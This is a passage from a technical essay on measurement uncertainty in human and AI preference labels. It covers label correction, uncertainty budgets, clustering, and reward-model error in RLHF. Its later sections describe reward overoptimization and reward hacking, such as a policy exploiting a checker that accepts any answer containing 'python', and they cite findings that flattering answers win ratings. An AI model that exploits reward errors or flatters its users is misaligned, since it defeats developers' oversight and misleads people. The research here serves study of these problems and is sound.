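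Subtler defects are more informative. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and, for a user who believed each one, wrote a reply that agreed convincingly and another that explained the mistake. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each pair. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. Labelers would probably do better on ordinary false answers, because the researchers had used a reward model to choose each false reply from 4,096 attempts.

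Developers can also use planted defects to measure length bias by putting the defect in the longer answer in half of the pairs and in the shorter answer in the other half. Suppose labelers choose the sound answer 90% of the time when it is longer and 70% when it is shorter. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.85. Their average, 1.52, is the effect of the defect, and half their difference, 0.67, is the effect of length. These results apply to factual defects like the planted ones, but not to a choice between a blunt answer and a gentle one, where nobody can plant an error that everyone would recognize.

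Expert panels can judge unaltered answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analysed votes from more than 736 clinicians, who chose between pairs of AI answers and also scored each answer on several criteria. In 5,168 comparisons with full data, the chosen answer scored no higher than the other on harmlessness in 46.0% of cases and on accuracy in 39.0%. They conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety.

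Those percentages are mostly ties. The chosen answer was worse on harmlessness in only 4.0% of votes. When the two harmlessness scores differed, clinicians preferred the less harmful answer 93% of the time. However, the same clinician gave both the vote and the scores, so liking an answer may have raised its harmlessness score. Using the scores to check the votes would require an independent panel to supply them.

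The ties are still a problem if the votes are read as a measure of safety. When two answers are equally harmless, clinicians choose between them for other reasons, and winning answers were longer on average. Elhassan and colleagues point out that more votes can make the ranking more certain even if it doesn't order models by safety.

Comparing raters by experience does not show who is right either. In the legal study, lawyers with at least 20 years of practice chose the version meant to be better 56% of the time, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have been worse at the task, or they may have been less impressed by length, since the version meant to be better was nearly always longer.

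Later outcomes can show whether an answer helped, which a panel can only predict. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated affirming answers higher, but those answers made them less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the conflict, by 28% in the described conflicts and 10% in their own. Online voters had judged the person to be in the wrong in the described conflicts, but there was no such verdict on participants' own conflicts, where an apology may not always have been due. The experiments also measured what people said they would do, not what they did.

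Outcomes also depend on more than the answer. Yang and colleagues rejected court results as a reference for legal briefs because the facts of a case, or law that clearly favours one side, can decide it regardless of how good the briefs are. Outcomes work best as a reference when a developer can assign answers at random and wait for a result that everyone accepts, such as whether the wine stain came out.

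Independent labeling teams are the easiest substitute to arrange, but they can only show how the teams' biases differ. Suppose one team adds 0.8 to the longer answer's score and another adds 0.5. Comparing their labels on the same pairs shows the 0.3 difference but not which team is closer to the truth, and the average of their scores for the longer answer is still 0.65 too high.

### Correcting a share

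Once reference pairs have shown how often labelers are right, a developer can correct a result. Suppose labelers choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and the developer wants to know p, the share of pairs in which the longer answer really is better. Let s be the probability that they choose the longer answer when it is better, and t the probability that they choose the shorter answer when that is better. Then

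observed share = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

p = (observed share + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

If labelers are right 80% of the time in both cases, this is the earlier correction for random flips, with a flip rate of 20%, and p is 0.40/0.60, or about 67%.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. If labelers are right 90% of the time when the longer answer is better and 70% of the time when the shorter one is, as in the example with planted defects, p is 0.30/0.60, or 50%. Average accuracy on the reference pairs is 80% in both examples, but this correction lowers the result by 10 points, while the other raises it by 7.

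Correction also adds uncertainty, because s and t are estimates. Suppose the 60% comes from 1,000 independent labels, with a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points, and the developer estimated s and t, both 80%, from 100 reference judgments each, with an uncertainty of 4 points each. Dividing by 0.6 turns the 1.5 points into 2.6. The uncertainty in s contributes 4.4 points and the uncertainty in t contributes 2.2, so the corrected 67% has a standard uncertainty of 5.6 points. Even unlimited ordinary labels would reduce this only to 5.0. With only 25 reference judgments for each accuracy, the uncertainty would be about 10 points, which is larger than the correction.

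The calculation also assumes that labelers are as accurate on ordinary pairs as on reference pairs. If they are right 90% of the time on easy planted defects but 80% on ordinary pairs, the developer will calculate 62.5% instead of 67%. Errors in the reference answers would add bias that the calculated uncertainty doesn't include.

### AI judges checked against human labels

Developers often test an AI judge by how often it agrees with people, which makes human labels the reference. Suppose labelers are right on 80% of pairs. A judge that is right on 90% and makes errors independently of theirs will agree with them on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. A judge that copies all their mistakes will agree on 100% but be right on only 80%. Choosing the judge with the higher agreement therefore selects the less accurate one, which also shares the labelers' bias towards length or a confident tone.

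In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) examined what disagreement between people and models means. They repeated labeling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text was about gun control. The three researchers and 13 language models independently labeled 100 texts per study using the same written rules.

In the seven studies where people agreed more, the average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 between people and 0.47 to 0.64 between a model and a person, for every model except the oldest. In the other seven studies, the average was 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between the same models and people. The models disagreed with each other about three times as often on texts where the three people disagreed as on texts where they were unanimous. After the rules for one task were clarified, agreement between people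 rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models' agreement with people rose too.

A mismatch between an AI judge and a human label therefore doesn't show which is wrong. The model or the person may have made a mistake, or the rules may allow both labels. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human labels. Their evidence for this conclusion is weaker, because similar agreement rates don't rule out errors that people and models share. They also studied yes-or-no questions with written rules, whereas preference labels usually leave much more to the labeler's judgment.

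AI judges can add biases of their own, and repeating their judgments won't reveal these biases. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small open models scored the same 300 answers three times. One gave identical scores for 97.3% of the answers and the other for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34. They also scored answers 23 and 10 points higher than people did on a 100-point scale. These models are far weaker than current ones, but a stronger judge could also be consistently wrong. Giving the judge the same planted-defect pairs as the human labelers would test both against a reference that neither supplied.

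Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range when some pairs have no single defensible judgment. Suppose reviewers find that 20 of 100 pairs are ambiguous and that the longer answer is better in 50 of the other 80. The share in which the longer answer is better then lies between 50% and 70%, depending on how the ambiguous pairs are counted. More labels would not narrow that range, but clearer instructions might.

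## Adding the sources of error into one uncertainty budget

The corrected share of 67% in the earlier example had a standard uncertainty of 5.6 points, which combined the uncertainties of the ordinary labels and the reference judgments. An uncertainty budget extends this calculation to every source of error that someone has measured or can reasonably estimate, including the choice of labelers and the design of the task.

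### The combination rule

The standard method comes from JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide to expressing uncertainty in any field of measurement. Let u_i be the standard uncertainty of input i, and let c_i be how far the result moves when that input changes by one unit. If the errors in the inputs are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is

u = √(c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂² + …)

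When every component is already in points of the final result, each c is 1 and the rule becomes a root sum of squares. Large components dominate the total. Combining 3 points with 1 point gives 3.2, so removing the smaller source would only lower the total to 3.

If the errors in inputs i and j have a correlation of r, the sum under the root must also include the term 2c_i c_j r u_i u_j. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors, all calibrated against the same standard with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. Connected in series, they have a total uncertainty of 1 ohm, because an error in the standard affects all ten in the same direction. Leaving out the correlation terms would give 0.32 ohms. Ten weekly batches of labels collected under the same ambiguous instructions also share an error. If the wording contributes 2.5 points of uncertainty to each batch, it also contributes 2.5 points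 to their average, rather than the 0.8 points expected from independent errors.

Correlation can also reduce uncertainty. Suppose two models are each compared with the same third model, and each win rate has a standard uncertainty of 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the win rates has an uncertainty of 4.9 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because the same people judged both models on the same screen, the uncertainty of the difference is 2.2 points.

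Once uncertainty components are expressed as standard deviations, JCGM treats Type A components, which come from repeated results, the same way as Type B components, which come from other information. If an analyst knows only that a correction could be wrong by up to *a* points in either direction, with all values in that range equally likely, its standard uncertainty is *a*/√3. This estimate is not necessarily less reliable than a standard deviation estimated from a few results, which is itself uncertain by about 24% for ten results and 35% for five.

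### A real budget, for AI labels

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, built a budget of this kind from labels that AI models gave, not people. Seven language models marked 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The researchers used 12 task designs, which combined three choices:

- The model answered both questions together, with either one first, or answered them separately.
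- It saw one tweet at a time or six.
- It gave only labels, or labels with a confidence score.

Each model labeled every tweet three times under each design, which gave 252 estimates of the share of offensive tweets. Reiter and colleagues split the variance of these estimates into components.

| Source | Standard deviation (points) | Variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.3% |
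| Repeated runs | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.3% |
| Task design | 5.60 | 31.36 | 73.6% |
| Model choice | 3.25 | 10.56 | 24.8% |
| Combined | 6.53 | 42.61 | 100% |

Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.5 points, while the full budget gives plus or minus 12.8 points. For hate speech, the combined standard deviation was 9.03 points, and model choice was the largest component. GPT-5.4 marked 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech, while GPT-4o-mini marked 39.8% of the same tweets.

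Labels from repeated runs of one model and design had a median kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.76 between different designs for the same model. Repeating the task with one design would therefore not have revealed the additional disagreement between designs.

The design effect for offensive language was 76.7, so the estimate is about as uncertain as one from 39 randomly sampled tweets with no other source of error. The design effect depends on the sample size, however. With 30,000 tweets, the sampling variance would be a tenth as large and the design effect would rise to about 758, but the combined uncertainty would barely change, from 6.53 points to 6.49. The combined uncertainty is therefore more useful to report.

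The budget also applies to a researcher who might have picked any of the seven models. The share of tweets that Llama 3.1 8B marked as offensive fell by 20 points when it saw six at a time, while no other model's share changed by more than 6 points. By a rough calculation from each model's results, this drop accounts for about half of the task-design variance. GPT-5.4 was much steadier, and its average responses to the design choices imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. A researcher who had already chosen GPT-5.4 would have a combined uncertainty closer to 1.7 points than 6.5.

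Reiter and colleagues reanalyzed 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets, collected with five versions of the task in the Annotation Sensitivity experiment. Across versions, the share of tweets rated offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and the share rated hateful 2.7 points. Across the six AI designs that didn't ask for confidence, the standard deviations were 4.6 and 5.1 points. The human figures are rough because there were only five versions, and they don't isolate task design because different people worked on each version.

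Developers can't simply use the AI figures for human labelers. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people marked as offensive by 6.0 points but raised the share that AI marked by 2.7 points. Even the smaller human figure is more than three times the sampling error for 3,000 tweets.

### An invented budget, for human preferences

No comparable budget seems to exist for human preference labels, so this example uses invented numbers. A developer has 22 people compare models A and B on 2,500 prompts, with one label per prompt. After a correction for response length, 56% of the labels favor A.

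| Source | Basis for the estimate | Standard uncertainty (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Scatter of 2,500 labels | 1.0 | 8% |
| Labelers | Personal shares vary by 7 points; 7/√22 | 1.5 | 19% |
| Occasion | Part of the task repeated a month later | 0.5 | 2% |
| Task design | Four versions tried in a pilot, one used | 2.5 | 52% |
| Bias correction | Could be wrong by up to 2.6 points; 2.6/√3 | 1.5 | 19% |
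| Combined | √(1.0 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 6.25 + 2.25) | 3.5 | 100% |

A report would usually include only the uncertainty in the first row. Doubling that uncertainty gives an interval of 54% to 58%, which makes A look clearly better. Doubling the combined uncertainty gives 49% to 63%, which includes 50%. The developer therefore doesn't yet know which model people prefer, though it is probably A.

Even this interval is slightly too narrow. A multiplier of 2 suits well-estimated components, but the largest component here was estimated from only four versions. The adjustment for this in JCGM's guide raises the multiplier to about 2.2 and widens the interval to between 48% and 64%.

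The occasion row covers only shifts that affect all the labelers at once, such as a change in what people expect from a chatbot. It leaves out one person's momentary inconsistency because that already adds to the scatter of the 2,500 labels, and JCGM warns against counting the same effect twice. If the same 22 people also judged the reference pairs used to correct for length, errors in the labeler and correction rows might be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined uncertainty would be 3.8 points.

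Whether the budget needs the task-design row depends on what the developer wants to claim. If the measurand is the share of people who prefer A under this exact wording and screen, the other versions measure something else and the row is unnecessary. The combined uncertainty then falls to 2.4 points, the interval becomes 51% to 61%, and A wins. If the claim is that people prefer A, without mention of the screen, the row has to stay. Each interval is correct for its own claim, but developers who use the narrow one often make the broad claim.

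Sample-size calculations usually leave these rows out. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates that a study needs about 2.63/δ² judgments for a 90% chance of detecting a preference, where δ is the win rate's distance from 50%. A win rate of 56% therefore requires about 731 judgments. The invented study has over three times as many labels and still can't exclude a tie. Lee describes these figures as best cases, since dependence between judgments can only make detection harder.

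Lee also suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and gives an example with 50. A share of 56% from 50 judgments has a standard uncertainty of 7 points, which is larger than the 6-point lead. If the true lead were 13 points, 156 judgments would be enough, but if it were zero, no number would be enough. So a pilot of that size can identify a large lead but can't determine how many labels are needed to detect a small one.

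### Clustering: 50,000 labels worth 1,925

The labeler row reflects *clustering*. Labels from one person resemble each other more than labels from different people do, so each further label from that person adds less information. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, which the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965. If each person supplies B labels and the correlation between two labels from the same person is ρ, then

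design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

Suppose 40 people supply 50,000 labels, or 1,250 each, and the correlation ρ between labels from the same person is 0.02. If 56% of all labels favor A, most people's personal shares then lie between about 49% and 63%. Even this small correlation gives a design effect of 1 + 0.02 × 1,249, or 26, so the 50,000 labels carry about as much information as 1,925 independent ones. The standard uncertainty of the share is 1.1 points, compared with 0.2 points if all the labels were independent.

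However many labels these 40 people supply, the effective sample size cannot exceed 40/0.02, or 2,000 independent labels. The first 25,000 labels give an effective sample size of 1,855, and the next 25,000 add only 70. If 80 people shared the original 50,000 labels, the effective sample size would be about 3,709.

These results depend heavily on ρ. The 50,000 labels would be worth about 6,900 independent ones if ρ were 0.005 and about 790 if it were 0.05. Such correlations can vary widely in AI benchmarks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped questions by 14 school and university subjects, with about 859 questions in each. For the typical pair of models, the correlation within subjects was 0.001 and the design effect was 1.9. For one pair, the gap between the models came mostly from particular subjects, so the correlation was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5.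 Labels from different people can also be correlated, which would further reduce the number of independent labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that shared working conditions may cause this.

The design effect for labelers and the labeler row account for the same labeler effect, so a budget should include only one. In the invented study, 22 people gave about 114 labels each. With ρ at 0.02, the design effect is 3.3, which raises the sampling uncertainty from 1.0 to 1.8 points. Combining the prompt and labeler rows, √(1.0² + 1.5²), also gives 1.8 points.

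### More prompts, more labelers or more task versions?

*Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, uses variance components to plan the next study. A *generalizability study* estimates the components from a crossed design of the kind used to test gauges. A *decision study* then calculates how the uncertainty would change with other numbers of items, raters or conditions. For the invented budget, the variance in squared points is

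2,500/prompts + 49.5/labelers + 6.25/versions + 2.5

where the final 2.5 comes from the occasion and the bias correction. The developer can compare possible purchases by changing one number at a time.

| Change to the study | Combined uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.46 |
| 5,000 prompts instead of 2,500 | 3.39 |
| 44 labelers instead of 22, same number of labels | 3.30 |
| Two task versions, same number of labels | 2.98 |
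| Four task versions, same number of labels | 2.70 |

Doubling the number of labels is the most expensive change and helps least. Splitting the existing labels between two versions of the task brings the lower end of the interval to just above 50%, if the average is still 56%. Even with unlimited prompts, labelers and versions, 1.6 points of uncertainty would remain, and only better reference pairs or labels from other dates could reduce it.

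*How many prompts, models, and runs?* shows the same pattern with simulated AI ratings of written requests. The *generalizability coefficient*, the share of variance that reflects real differences between the texts, was 0.74 for one rating. Five runs of the same model and instructions raised it to 0.78, while four ratings from two models and two wordings of the instructions raised it to 0.88. These gains depend on the variance components that the tutorial's author chose for the simulation, so other data could favor a different mix of models, wordings and runs.

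A developer can also add raters cheaply by using AI models. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared two people and seven AI models as raters of 120 essays by learners of Chinese. The people were more reliable overall, but combining both kinds of rater improved reliability. Two people are too few to show how many human raters a developer should hire.

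A developer must also decide whether to have several people judge the same prompt. Let N be the total number of labels, k the number of people per prompt, σ_p² the variance between prompts and σ_e² the remaining variance between labels. Leaving aside lasting differences between labelers, the average over all prompts has a variance of

(kσ_p² + σ_e²) / N

This is smallest when k is 1, so a developer who wants only the overall share should buy one label on each of as many prompts as possible. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that Dorner and Hardt reached a similar conclusion for large budgets, under certain assumptions about comparisons with two possible answers. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) examined the related task of predicting how a whole panel would label each item. At all 15 simulated budgets, spreading the labels over more items did better than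 concentrating them on fewer, and the advantage was statistically significant at 14.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found that the best number of people to label each item depends on what the study compares. They simulated a model that answers as people do and another with 30% of its answers randomly changed, then looked for the fewest human labels that could tell them apart. In a dataset of safety ratings of 350 conversations by 123 people, comparing the models with the full spread of human answers took about 1,000 labels, with 100 people per conversation. Comparing them with the most common human answer took 5,000 labels, with 40 people per conversation. On a dataset of toxic comments, one label per comment was often enough.

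Those toxic comments came in batches of 20, and the same people rated every comment in a batch. When Pandita and colleagues kept the batches together in the simulation, the number of labels needed to compare accuracy was 2,500, five times the 500 needed when every label was treated as independent.

But Chew and colleagues warn that sparse data can confound the effects of items and people. A developer with one label per prompt therefore couldn't estimate the components for the next budget. A sensible compromise is to have several people judge a small share of the prompts more than once and spread the remaining labels widely.

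### The cost objection

For AI labels, measuring these sources of error takes little money away from buying more labels. Reiter and colleagues paid $0.73 for three runs over all 3,000 tweets with GPT-4o-mini and $12.33 with GPT-5.4, when the models saw one tweet at a time and gave no confidence score. They recommend comparing at least two reasonable task designs, though two are too few to estimate the full spread.

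People cost far more, and each new version of a task needs instructions, a tested screen and some training. But a pilot can be small compared with the main project. If 20 people each judge 50 pairs under two versions, they supply 2,000 labels, or 4% of a 50,000-label project. In the clustering example, the last 25,000 labels added only as much information to the estimated share as 70 independent labels would. A developer who knew that could have spent part of the money for those labels on recruiting more people.

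The objection is stronger when the labels are for training. The last 25,000 labels hardly improve the estimate of the overall share, but they can still improve a reward model on prompts that the first 25,000 didn't cover. A full budget is also unnecessary when the result is lopsided. If 80% of labels favor A, an uncertainty of 3.5 points doesn't change the decision, so a rough upper limit for each source is enough. A full budget is worth the effort when the margin is a few points, as it often is between successive versions of a model.

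### Sources missing from the list

The more serious objection is that a budget includes only the errors someone thought of. JCGM acknowledges in its guide that nobody can include an unrecognized systematic effect in the uncertainty, even though the effect contributes to the error. A precise-looking total of 3.5 points could therefore give readers more confidence than an admission of ignorance would.

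In the tutorial's simulation, AI ratings rose 0.23 points more than simulated human ratings, on a six-level scale, for each standard deviation of text length. The AI ratings still passed every check of reliability and agreement with the human ratings. The bias raised the generalizability coefficient because all the models shared it, so the calculation counted it as a real difference between texts. The bias appeared only in a comparison of the gap between AI and human scores with the length of each text.

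Reiter and colleagues acknowledge that their budget also has gaps. They did not vary the wording of the instructions, the models' sampling temperature or the date, and they tested no Claude or Gemini model. Their interval of plus or minus 12.8 points could therefore be too narrow for a researcher who is free to change any of these.

The choice of task versions is another weak point. A developer who tries four nearly identical screens will find almost no uncertainty from task design, while one who includes a version with different criteria will overestimate it. The tutorial recommends fixing the scoring criteria first, varying only features that shouldn't matter, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent. This still leaves room for judgment, but if the developer publishes the list of versions, critics can point out what is missing, which they can't do when only a sampling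 error is reported.

Developers can also test a budget against results they didn't use to build it. Suppose two projects measure the same preference with different labelers and screens, and each reports a standard uncertainty of 3.5 points. If both budgets are complete and their errors are independent, the results should differ by less than about 10 points 95% of the time. A difference of 15 points would suggest that at least one budget omits an important source of error. Close agreement would be weaker evidence that the budgets are complete, because the two projects may share a bias.

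## What label error does to the learned reward and the trained model

An uncertainty budget covers a figure calculated directly from labels, such as the share of people who prefer model A. Training adds two stages. Fitting a reward model to the labels averages out many of their errors. Optimizing a language model against that reward then favours answers that the reward model scores too highly because of the errors that remain.

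### The uncertainty of a fitted reward

Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If that probability drops sharply when a score moves away from its best value, the labels determine the score well. If it hardly drops, many other scores would fit almost as well. The curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, which statisticians call the *Fisher information*, measures this. In the Bradley-Terry model, one label on a pair contributes p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing A, and n independent labels give the score difference a standard uncertainty of

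1 / √(n p(1 − p))

For the wine-stain answers, where 77 of 100 labelers chose A, the information is 17.7, which gives the same uncertainty of 0.24 as before. Each label adds 0.25 to the information when a pair splits evenly, but only 0.03 when it splits 97 to 3.

A reward model also has to score answers that nobody compared, so it relies on features of the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a formula for the information in comparisons when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Each comparison provides information only about the features on which the two answers differ. Suppose there are 400 labels on pairs where only one answer gives reasons, and 77% of them favor that answer. Another ten labels, evenly split, are on pairs where only one answer uses bullet points. The uncertainty is 0.12 for the value of reasons and 0.63 for the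 value of bullet points. The reward model would probably do well on more pairs of the same kind, because in almost all of them only one answer gives reasons. But if training fills the language model's answers with bullet points, their scores will depend on a value estimated from only ten labels.

The formula also assumes that the labels are independent. Suppose ten people each judge ten pairs in which only answer A has bullet points, and they choose A 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 3 times. The total is again 77 out of 100, but some of these people clearly like bullet points more than others. To allow for this, an analyst subtracts the predicted 7.7 from each person's count, squares the ten differences and adds them up, which gives 52.1. The uncertainty is then

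√52.1 / 17.7 = 0.41

instead of 0.24. The 95% interval for the bullet-point bonus widens from 0.7–1.7 to 0.4–2.0, and with only ten people even that is probably too narrow. Statisticians call this a *sandwich* estimate, because with several features the matrix of squared totals stands between two copies of the inverse information matrix.

*RankJudge* (2026) uses sandwich estimates for Bradley-Terry scores of AI judges, but groups the results by pair. Human labels should usually be grouped by person. Another method refits the model many times, each time on a random draw of people, keeping each person's labels together. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) did this 4,000 times with PRISM participants to get an interval for the benefit of adjusting to each person's rating scale.

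Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, calculate intervals for labelers who differ in how closely they follow the reward. Their model is

P(A over B) = σ(k × (r_A − r_B))

where k depends on the labeler's age, education, familiarity with language models and other characteristics. Someone with a k of 2 picks the better answer more reliably than someone with a k of 1, and a k of 0 amounts to tossing a coin. The same labels have to determine both k and the rewards, so the intervals for the rewards are wider than if k were known.

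Researchers built 42,306 comparisons from PRISM and trained a reward model on 80% of them. For two film reviews with estimated rewards of 0.49 and 0.47, the 95% interval for the difference was −1.14 to 1.18, which includes zero, so they called the comparison a tie. For two Bloody Mary recipes with estimated rewards of 1.45 and −0.10, the interval was 0.38 to 2.71, entirely above zero, so the first recipe clearly won. When they compared two language models this way on 805 prompts, one model had only six more wins than the other.

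These intervals are too narrow in one respect, because Liu and colleagues treat all the comparisons as independent although they come from about 1,500 people. They are probably too wide in another, because Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two rewards as if their errors were unrelated. Both rewards depend on the same fitted weights, so much of the error should cancel in the difference. The model also lets k vary between people but gives everyone the same preferences. According to the statisticians' survey, methods that handle adaptively chosen comparisons and differing labelers together are still largely missing.

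None of these intervals covers a bias that all labelers share, such as the one that stressful working conditions might cause, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*.

### What an ensemble can detect

The formulas above assume fixed features, but developers usually retrain the whole network, for which the calculation is much harder. A common substitute is an *ensemble*, several reward models whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. (Halpern and colleagues' sets of reward models have another purpose, reproducing how people split.)

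*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data, varying only the final layer. The variance of the ten scores for an answer averaged more than 4 on each of four benchmarks, or a standard deviation of more than 2. The paper attributes the disagreement to limited data and randomness in training. Some of it may be harmless, because each reward model has its own arbitrary zero. Measuring the variance of score differences between answers would remove that effect.

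An ensemble of this kind captures how much the result depends on the accidents of fitting. It can also reflect the choice of labelers if each member learns from a different random draw of people. It can't reveal an error that every member has learned. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error of J members, each with error variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between their errors:

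σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With ten members, a σ² of 1 and independent errors, the average score has an error variance of 0.1. If ρ is 0.5, the error variance is 0.55, and adding members cannot bring it below 0.5. The expected disagreement between members, measured as the variance of their scores, is 0.9 with independent errors and 0.45 with a ρ of 0.5, so the members of the more accurate ensemble disagree twice as much.

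Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal the shared part, just as labels alone can't reveal a bias that every labeler shares. AI judges share biases too, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that combining judges reduces each one's own bias but not the shared ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite a finding that nine leading AI judges together are worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.44.

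### How far to discount a high score

Suppose a language model writes 100 answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n* selection. Some answers score highly because they are good and others because the reward model overrates them. The winner is usually both good and overrated. If the true reward r and the error e are independent and normally distributed, and scores and true values are both deviations from their averages, the expected true value of an answer is

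score × var(r) / (var(r) + var(e))

When the error has half the standard deviation of the true reward, its variance is a quarter as large, so the factor is 1/1.25, or 0.8. In units of the true reward's standard deviation, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of 2.8 and an average true value of 2.2. Selection without error would reach an average true value of 2.5. With 10,000 answers, the average score rises to 4.3 and the average true value to 3.4.

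The same factor applies to the usual form of RLHF training, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β). Across the model's answers, the average score rises by var(score)/β and the average true reward by var(r)/β. With a β of 0.5, the score rises by 2.5 and the true reward by 2.0. Independent normal error therefore inflates the apparent improvement by a quarter, but stronger optimization still produces better answers.

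The factor's accuracy depends on the estimate of var(e). In the ensemble with a ρ of 0.5, the average score has an error variance of 0.55, which gives a factor of 1/1.55, or 0.65, if the true reward has a variance of 1. An analyst who treated the members' disagreement as the whole error would put that variance at 0.05 and the factor at 0.95. The factor can also discount scores too much, since some training methods already pull uncertain scores towards the average. Raj uses a weight of the same form to pull each person's rating scale towards the average scale, more strongly when the person's own ratings determine it poorly. On PRISM, this reduced the error in predicting people's scores by 8.6%, compared with 7.0% for personal scales without the pull.

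Heavy-tailed errors, a few of which are enormous, are more dangerous than normal errors with the same variance. A reward model might be exactly right except on one answer in 1,000, whose score it raises by 10. The error has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so the formula gives a factor of 0.91. The highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average true value of about 2.3, because nine batches in ten contain no overrated answer. Among 10,000 answers, about ten are overrated, and one of them almost always wins. The winner's average score is much higher than with 100 answers, but its average true value is only about 1.5.

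Afrin and Shihab's guarantee excludes such cases because it assumes that the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Under that assumption, they prove that the expected overstatement of the best of K answers is at most √(2v ln K), where v is the error variance. When v is 0.25, increasing K from 100 to 10,000 raises the bound only from 1.5 to 2.1.

An error linked to a feature of the text can be worse still, because a language model can learn to produce that feature in every answer. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of training with automatic rewards, such as checks of mathematical answers, and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one experiment they describe, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, reversing the rewards on a random 40% of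 questions lowered accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%.

Human labels seldom contain errors as crude as the "python" error, but a reward model can exaggerate a mild tendency in them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a test for this that compares how strongly a feature predicts people's choices and the reward model's choices on the same altered answers. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs is a weaker check because those pairs come from the model before optimization, and training may move it towards answers that were rare or absent in the labelled data.

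### Experiments that followed error into the trained model

Nobody can observe the true reward of a chatbot answer, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model play the part of the labelers. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized language models against the smaller ones and scored the results with the large one. As optimization continued, the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the curve was close to

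d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from the starting model's, and a and b are constants. The peak comes at d = a/2b. Independent normal error would never cause a fall, so the reward models must have had errors of a worse kind.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels reversed. Choosing answers by the lowest score in an ensemble, or by the average score minus a penalty for disagreement, almost eliminated the fall in best-of-n selection. However, they reversed labels at random and used the same model to supply the labels and judge the outcome, so the experiment couldn't include a bias shared by all the labels. Afrin and Shihab cite later work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles still made the errors that all their members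 shared.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest a similar rise and fall with human labels. They used the reward model trained on PRISM to choose the best of 20 to 128 answers, then scored the winners with another reward model. The average score was 253 for the best of 20, 295 for the best of 40 and 244 for the best of 128. Choosing by the lower end of each answer's interval improved results in 17 of 20 comparisons, but by at most about 3%, and the score still fell from 300 at 40 answers to 250 at 128. The lower end allows for uncertainty in the fit but not for shared bias. Liu and colleagues don't report uncertainties for these averages, so the exact shape of the curve may be partly due to chance.

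Most newer experiments reverse labels at random. Reward models tolerate this well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered accuracy on a standard benchmark from 84% to 76%. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) measured the trained language model instead. The table shows the percentage of its answers that beat those of the model before preference training. Dr. DPO is a version of DPO designed to withstand bad labels.

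| Dataset | Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless answers | DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless answers | Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 |
| Summaries of online posts | DPO | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Summaries of online posts | Dr. DPO | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |

Ordinary DPO improved the model even with 40% of labels reversed. This fits the earlier result that random flips shrink the gaps between scores but keep the scores in the same order. The first column also includes some label error, because the original labels contained mistakes.

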